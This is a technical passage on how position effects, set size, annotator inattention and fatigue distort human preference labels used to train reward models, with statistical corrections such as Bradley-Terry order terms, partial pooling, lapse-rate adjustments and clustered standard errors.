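Larger choice sets can make a reward model overfit even when every label is right. In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together for InstructGPT in 2022, one pass through the data could use the same response for eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted. Their reward models also tended to overfit when trained for more than one pass through the data.

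Keeping each prompt's pairs together and averaging their penalties stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on unseen data. It also took much less computation, because the model scored each of the nine responses only once.

The averaging also gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, so each pair in the larger set counts for a sixth as much. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a careful ranking of nine nearly equal responses carries about 3.2 times as much information as a ranking of four, so averaging gives large sets too little weight. If annotators order the lower ranks carelessly, the smaller weight is a sensible precaution.

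Pairs from one ranking can also distort a reward model's test results. If a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, the model has already been trained on the test responses and how they compared with others in the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets.

### The missing experiment

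No published training run appears to have used labels distorted by position or set size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a reward model will learn any consistent shift in the labels, but they didn't train one to test this.

Researchers could run a first test without annotators by starting with a known score for each response, simulating choices with a slot bonus of 0.13 or 0.79, and training reward models on the results. One version would randomise the order, and another would always put a particular model's responses in the favoured slot. A third would have no slot bonus but the same number of random label flips as the first. If the theory is right, random order should mostly shrink the margins, while the fixed order should teach the reward model to favour that model's style.

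Simulated annotators can't show how set size affects people, so a second test would need human annotators. They would spend the same number of hours labeling pairs as labeling sets of four, and researchers would train a separate reward model on the labels from each. Comparing the two models would show whether the extra information from larger sets outweighs any drop in how carefully people label.

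Both tests need trustworthy test labels. If the test labels were collected on the same screen as the training labels, they share its bias, and a model that has learned the bias will look more accurate. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training data almost as well as those of annotators within it (69.6% against 72.4%). That suggests the models had not merely learned individual tastes, but it can't rule out a bias that all the annotators shared.

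The test set would also need about 9,000 pairs to reliably detect a one-point difference in accuracy between two reward models that disagree on 11% of pairs, as in Wu's experiment with 10% of labels flipped. Careful judges would have to see each pair in both orders.

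## Statistical corrections and how well they work

A developer who finds a bias in existing labels can try to estimate and remove it, which is much cheaper than collecting new labels. Statisticians have had a simple model of order effects since the 1970s, and it works well on AI judges. Researchers have barely tested models of careless ranking and tiredness on preference labels.

### An extra term for order

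In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives a version equivalent to

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b × x

where x is 1 if response i comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive b means that annotators favour the first slot.

Suppose that response i wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.490 and 0.160. Their average, 0.325, is the score gap, and half their difference, 0.165, is the order effect b. Without it, i would win 58.1% of the time.

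The correction matters most when the order is unbalanced. If i came first in 80% of trials, its raw win rate would be 60.4%, implying a gap of 0.42, which is 30% too large. If i came first in half the trials, its raw win rate would be 58.0% and the implied gap 0.323, so the correction would change almost nothing.

To use the model in training, a developer adds the order effect b to the difference between the two reward scores, learns b along with the reward model, and drops it after training. For simpler analyses, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Firth, 2005) describes software that fits an order effect directly.

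When each pair has only one label in each order, a program that fits a separate score gap for every pair will estimate b at about twice its true size. A safer method uses only the pairs in which the same slot won both times. If the first slot won twice in n₁ pairs and the second slot won twice in n₂, then b = ½ ln(n₁/n₂), because the score gaps cancel. For example, if n₁ is 150 and n₂ is 100, b is 0.20.

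Adding swapped copies of the data doesn't remove annotators' order bias. Wang and colleagues trained a model that reads both responses together, and they added a copy of each pair with the responses reversed. This discourages the model from favouring one position, but each copy keeps the original winner, so a response that won only because annotators read it last is still labelled the winner.

The best test of order terms used AI judges. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets, giving each judge its own order term and its own *sensitivity*, a multiplier on the score gap. The order terms reduced the average penalty for wrong predictions on unseen prompts by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, they also changed the top model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which also came first in a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. But when *OSCAR* used the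 judges' scores to predict those votes, the order terms reduced the penalty by only 1.5%.

An order term probably helps less with human labels than with labels from AI judges, one of which picked the first response in more than 99% of comparisons where it saw the same pair in both orders. With a bonus of 0.13, roughly the lean in the human labels of HelpSteer2-Preference, an order term could lower the penalty by at most about 0.3%.

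### When one order term is too simple

A single b can miss a position effect that changes direction with quality, like the one in Li and Epley's experiments.

Glickman modeled 24,888 games from US Open chess tournaments, letting the order effect, here White's advantage, vary with the two players' average strength. White won an estimated 54.5% of decisive games between evenly matched players of average strength, and 55.4% between evenly matched strong players. This model fitted best. But among the models in which draws depended on strength, the one with a constant advantage for White scored worse on the fit measure than the one with no advantage. White's advantage is so clear that this ranking is hard to believe, so the measure may not be reliable for small differences between models.

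The same formula could capture a position effect that reverses depending on response quality, but it would need a measure of how good both responses are. Comparisons within one prompt can't provide that measure because they show only the difference in quality. Separate helpfulness ratings could, although annotators who rate and compare on the same screen may carry a bias from one task to the other.

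Position may also affect weak preferences more than strong ones. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) extends the Bradley-Terry model to graded scales like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. A simple version would let position shift the log-odds of every grade by the same amount. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the shift toward Response 2 is about 0.11 when we count every preference, but 0.04 when we count only "better" and "much better". Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A model in which undecided annotators guess would probably fit better than one with a constant order term.

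### A separate bias for each annotator

Opposite habits cancel out in an average b. Giving each annotator a separate b solves this, but someone with few labels can easily appear biased by chance. *Partial pooling* treats the annotators' biases as draws from a bell curve, estimates its centre and width from everyone's labels, and pulls each person's estimate toward the centre. An individual estimate keeps a weight of

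τ² / (τ² + e²)

where τ is the spread of true biases between annotators and e is the standard error of that person's estimate.

Suppose that annotators' biases toward the left response, measured in log-odds, average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that one annotator picks the left response in 28 of 40 nearly equal pairs. The raw estimate of that annotator's bias is 0.85, and the pooled estimate is about 0.42. If the annotator had picked left in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the pooled estimate would be 0.81, because chance has less effect on a larger sample.

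*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which describes a dataset on mental healthcare, uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with annotator-specific parameters to reduce overfitting. Nobody appears to have published a test of pooled side biases on people comparing chatbot responses.

Partial pooling can fail when a few people always click one side and the rest have no bias. The biases in such a group don't follow a bell curve, so the model may correct too little for the people who always click one side. Ordinary fitting has the opposite problem, since it gives an infinite b for an annotator who picks left 40 times out of 40. The bias-reduced method in Firth's software gives a b of 4.4 in the simplest case.

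### Choices that ignore the responses

An order term assumes that annotators weigh position together with quality. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume instead that a worker sometimes judges the items and at other times reacts only to something irrelevant, such as the side of the screen. For position alone, their factorBT model is

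P(i beats j) = w × σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − w) × c

where w is the share of choices based on the items, and c is the chance that the worker otherwise picks i's slot.

One test of factorBT used 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. Simulated workers who always chose the left-hand passage were then added, up to one for every real worker. Of the methods compared, only factorBT kept its accuracy, and it was also the most accurate with no simulated workers. However, the test favoured factorBT because the simulated workers' behaviour matched its assumptions exactly.

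FactorBT did less well when the biases were mixed. Workers compared pages of search results from Google and Yandex, and the researchers added some simulated workers who favoured the left side and others who favoured Yandex. A simpler model without bias terms then looked more stable than factorBT. One simulation result is puzzling because the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, but the reported ranking accuracy was 0.51, about what guessing would give.

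If inattentive annotators choose at random between two responses shown in random order, lapses are easy to correct for. With a lapse rate of ε, the share among attentive choices is (observed share − ε/2) / (1 − ε). At a 12% lapse rate, an observed 60% becomes 61.4%, and an observed 90% becomes 95.5%. If the true lapse rate is 6%, the observed 90% should become 92.6% instead. The correction therefore changes lopsided pairs most, and those pairs are also the most sensitive to errors in the lapse rate.

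A person's lapse rate, the rate at which they choose at random, is hard to estimate. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fits a lapse rate and a level of precision for each of 253 people choosing between gambles, and warns that small amounts of data may not be enough to separate the two. This may not matter much for measuring preferences. In four of the five models, at least 199 of the 253 people had about the same estimated attitude to risk whether or not the error rates were fitted individually.

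Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, asked how many labels it takes to tell a fully attentive annotator from a less attentive one. Checking against an expert is inefficient because attentive people often disagree about close pairs. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator. They recommend repeating pairs instead. In their model, an annotator who pays attention to a fraction η of pairs gives the same answer twice with probability

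½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ reflects how often attentive people change their minds. The weakness of this test is that η and δ have the same effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time, which could mean 36% attention with stable tastes, or full attention with unstable ones.

The formula also assumes that inattentive people choose at random. Someone who always clicks left will match all their earlier choices if the repeats keep the original sides, and so will look perfectly attentive. Swapping the sides on half the repeats reduces that person's agreement to 50%, the rate expected from random choice.

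### Weights from web search

People who search the web often don't look at the lower results. In 2017 Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel corrected for this by weighting each click by the inverse of the chance that the user had looked at that position, which they called its *propensity*. If users look at the first result 90% of the time and the third 60% of the time, a click on the third counts one and a half times as much as a click on the first. Search engines can estimate these chances by randomly swapping results between positions.

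The method works less well for preference labels because annotators must choose a response even if they haven't read both. Suppose two responses are equally good, and one annotator in ten picks the first without reading the second. The first response then wins 55% of the time. Weighting the second response's wins by 1/0.9 lowers the first response's share only to 52.4%, because the votes of annotators who never read the second response still count.

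If annotators read everything, all the weights equal 1 and the method corrects nothing, even if order still affects judgments. The method also assumes that the chance of reading a response depends only on its position. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, annotators skipped more of the response they rejected, so how much they read seemed to depend also on the content. In positions that annotators rarely read, the weights become large, so a few unusual labels can have too much influence.

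### Lower ranks

Hausman and Ruud's 1987 model allows for less careful choices at lower ranks by multiplying every score by a factor that depends on the rank:

P(i gets rank r) = e^(c_r × s_i) / (sum of e^(c_r × s) over the remaining responses)

The factor for first place is 1, which represents full care. At that factor, labelers choose the better of two responses 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1. If the factor for second place is 0.5, they choose the better response only 62% of the time at the same score gap.

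Carelessness can remove much of the advantage of ranking. If the three factors for a ranking of four responses are 1, 0.7 and 0.4, the ranking gives only 16% more information per response read than pairs do, instead of 92% more, even with the best possible weighting.

Estimating the factors requires many rankings and the same scoring rule at every rank. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) instead estimates separate preferences for each of the top ranks. That suits school choice, where families may use different criteria for a first choice and a fallback. With preference data, the developer would have to decide which rank's preferences the reward model should learn.

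Accuracy need not decline steadily down the list. In *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012), people ranked others by how much they interacted with them, and researchers compared the rankings with observed behaviour. The middle ranks seemed the least accurate. An annotator who first picks out the best and worst responses could produce the same pattern, so estimating each factor separately is safer than assuming a steady decline.

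Some people may rank carefully throughout, while others rank only their favourites. Fok, Paap and van Dijk's 2012 model divides people into hidden groups by how many top places they fill by preference, and assumes that they order the rest at random. Suppose four responses have worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The probability of ranking them in that order is 1/8 for a careful annotator, 1/12 for one who cares only about first place, and 1/24 for one who ranks entirely at random. If 50% of annotators are careful, 30% care only about first place and 20% are random, seeing this ranking raises the probability that the annotator is careful from 50% to only 65%. The model therefore needs many rankings from each person.

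The model also assumes that people order the remaining responses at random, but some may number them down the screen. Researchers can check this if they stored the screen order. If an annotator orders the bottom three of four responses at random, those three should match their screen order in about one ranking in six. An annotator whose bottom three match in 15 of 30 rankings is almost certainly using this shortcut.

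A simpler option is to discard the lower ranks, as Chapman and Staelin suggested. If an annotator ranks nine responses, keeping only the first four picks, with each pick compared with the responses still available, preserves about 56% of the information in a careful full ranking. Discarding the lower ranks is a sensible precaution when there are too few rankings to estimate separate factors.

### Excluding biased annotators

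Some projects drop annotators who favour one side. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, had 60 experts each compare about 80 pairs of rewritten prompts or videos in random left-right order. They tested each expert for a significant side preference and discarded every judgment from those who had one. They don't report which test they used or how many experts they excluded.

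At the usual 5% threshold, such a test would wrongly flag about two of 60 unbiased experts and would miss many biased ones. The table shows how often the test would flag an annotator who picks a favoured side 55%, 60% or 70% of the time.

| Labels per annotator | Picks of one side needed | Catches a 55% lean | Catches a 60% lean | Catches a 70% lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 6% | 13% | 42% |
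| 80 | 50 | 11% | 37% | 94% |
| 300 | 168 | 39% | 93% | near 100% |
| 1,000 | 532 | 88% | near 100% | near 100% |

Counting several answers about one pair as separate evidence makes false alarms more common. The video experts rated each pair on three qualities. If each expert's side choices on the three had a correlation of 0.6, a test that treated them as independent would flag nearly one in five unbiased experts as biased.

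*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that flags annotators who favor one side, while limiting the share of flagged annotators who are unbiased. The method gives every annotator a side-bias term and an artificial copy of that term, which can fit the data only by chance. It flags an annotator only if the real term stands out clearly more than the copies do. In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased annotators, it flagged 48 to 50 of the biased ones, and about 10% to 13% of all flagged annotators were unbiased.

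That detection rate seems too high for weak biases. In the mildest case, position affected 10% of a biased annotator's 120 choices. If those choices all went to one side, the annotator would pick that side about 55% of the time, and a simple count would detect this only about one time in six. On real judgments of people's ages from photographs, the method flagged 17 annotators. One had chosen left all 63 times, but another had chosen left 32 times and right 48 times, a split that chance could easily produce. The method also takes into account which photographs appeared on each side, so the counts aren't its only evidence.

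Excluding annotators also discards useful labels, as Bugakova and colleagues point out. An annotator who clicks left without thinking on 20% of pairs and judges the rest carefully will pick left about 60% of the time. On close pairs in random order, that annotator still provides about 64% as much information as a careful one. A model with a separate order term for each annotator keeps this information and automatically gives almost no weight to annotators who always choose the same side.

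Screening out judges who seem insensitive to differences in quality can remove the wrong people if the screen ignores position. When each response appears first equally often, a judge who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time appears only 36% as sensitive as they really are. When Liu, Liu and colleagues added order terms to their model, the set of three least sensitive AI judges changed in three of the four datasets.

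Exclusion can also change whose preferences the data represent. Order effects in surveys were larger among people with less education, so screening out raters with a side bias might remove more of this group, along with any preferences they share. The consistency filter tested on PluriHarms tended to remove the more lenient raters. A project should publish its exclusion rule and report results with and without the excluded people.

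### Changes during a session

A correction for fatigue has to describe how the comparison changes, because a uniform shift in standards cancels out. One such model is

log-odds = (1 − kt) × (s_i − s_j) + (b + gt) × x + ht × (L_i − L_j)

where t runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end. A positive k means that annotators become less sensitive to quality, g measures the change in their side bias, and h measures a change in their taste for length, L. Developers can replace length with any feature they suspect.

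Small changes take a lot of data to find. If sensitivity falls by 10% over a session, the better response in a pair with a gap of 1 wins 71.1% of the time at the end instead of 73.1%. Detecting this reliably would take nearly 8,000 labels on such pairs from the start of sessions and as many from the end. Side bias can also change too quickly for a straight line to describe it well, as it did when the early left-hand preference faded in the Danish study of trips.

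Estimating the terms also requires a separate random order for each annotator. If careless annotators leave early, later labels can seem better even though nobody became more careful, so the model should compare each annotator's late labels with that annotator's early ones.

### Honest margins of error

A correction that treats every pair as independent can give the right estimate but make it look far more certain than it is. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, so the usual formula gives standard errors about 1.7 times too small. An annotator's labels are also correlated with each other. If each annotator gives 500 labels and any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.01, standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large as the formula gives.

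*Clustered standard errors* account for correlated judgments by adding up the prediction errors within each prompt, ranking or annotator and measuring how much those totals vary between clusters. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated judgments in which the responses to each prompt shared some noise. With the right model, 95% confidence intervals that treated judgments as independent contained the true win probability only 83% to 84% of the time. Clustering by prompt raised this to between 94.4% and 95.2%.

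Clustering doesn't correct bias. When the statistical model left out position, length and a judge's preference for related models, its clustered intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000. The share fell because the extra judgments narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

Standard errors for a preference dataset usually need to be clustered by both prompt and annotator, since each annotator labels many prompts and several annotators may label each prompt. This works poorly with only a handful of annotators, because they are too few to estimate how much annotators vary. Clustering by prompt alone doesn't account for how the result might change with different annotators.

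### What the data must record

None of these methods can recover information that a project never stored. Suppose response i beats response j 60.4% of the time and nobody recorded the order. The true gap could be 0.325, with i shown first in 80% of trials and a bonus of 0.165 for being first. It could also be 0.42, with no order effect. Or the two responses could be equally good, with i first in 80% of trials and a bonus of 0.72. All three give a 60.4% win rate, so collecting more labels without recording the order could not distinguish them.

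Correcting for order effects requires data in which the order is recorded and varies. If each model always appears in the same slot, only the sum of its strength and the slot's effect can be estimated. Some datasets record the order but lose it by storing each pair as "chosen" and "rejected".

A similar problem arises when the data don't record which responses were shown together. If a near-copy of A split A's votes, a developer who has only the resulting pairs will see an ordinary preference for B. The developer also can't fit the rank models, because every probability in them depends on which responses were still available.

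| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Slot of every response | Order terms and tests for side bias |
| Every response in the set, including those not chosen | Rank models and corrections for related models |
| Model that wrote each response | Separating position from model strength |
| Anonymous annotator ID | Individual biases and clustering by annotator |
| Prompt and ranking ID | Clustering of related pairs |
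| Time and place in the session | Terms for fatigue and drift |
| Ties, skips and guesses | Models of indecision and selective answering |
| Which pairs are repeats, and whether the sides changed | Estimates of label noise |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used public preference datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing records needed to check whether people answer consistently.

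A developer with incomplete records of the order can still calculate how large a position bias would have to be to change a conclusion. If position adds at most b to the log-odds in either direction, the true gap lies within b of the recorded one, whatever the order was. With a recorded gap of 0.42 and a bias of at most 0.2, the true gap lies between 0.22 and 0.62, so i is still ahead. A 15-point lead on Arena is a gap of 0.09, so without a record of the order, a bias of 0.1 could account for all of it.
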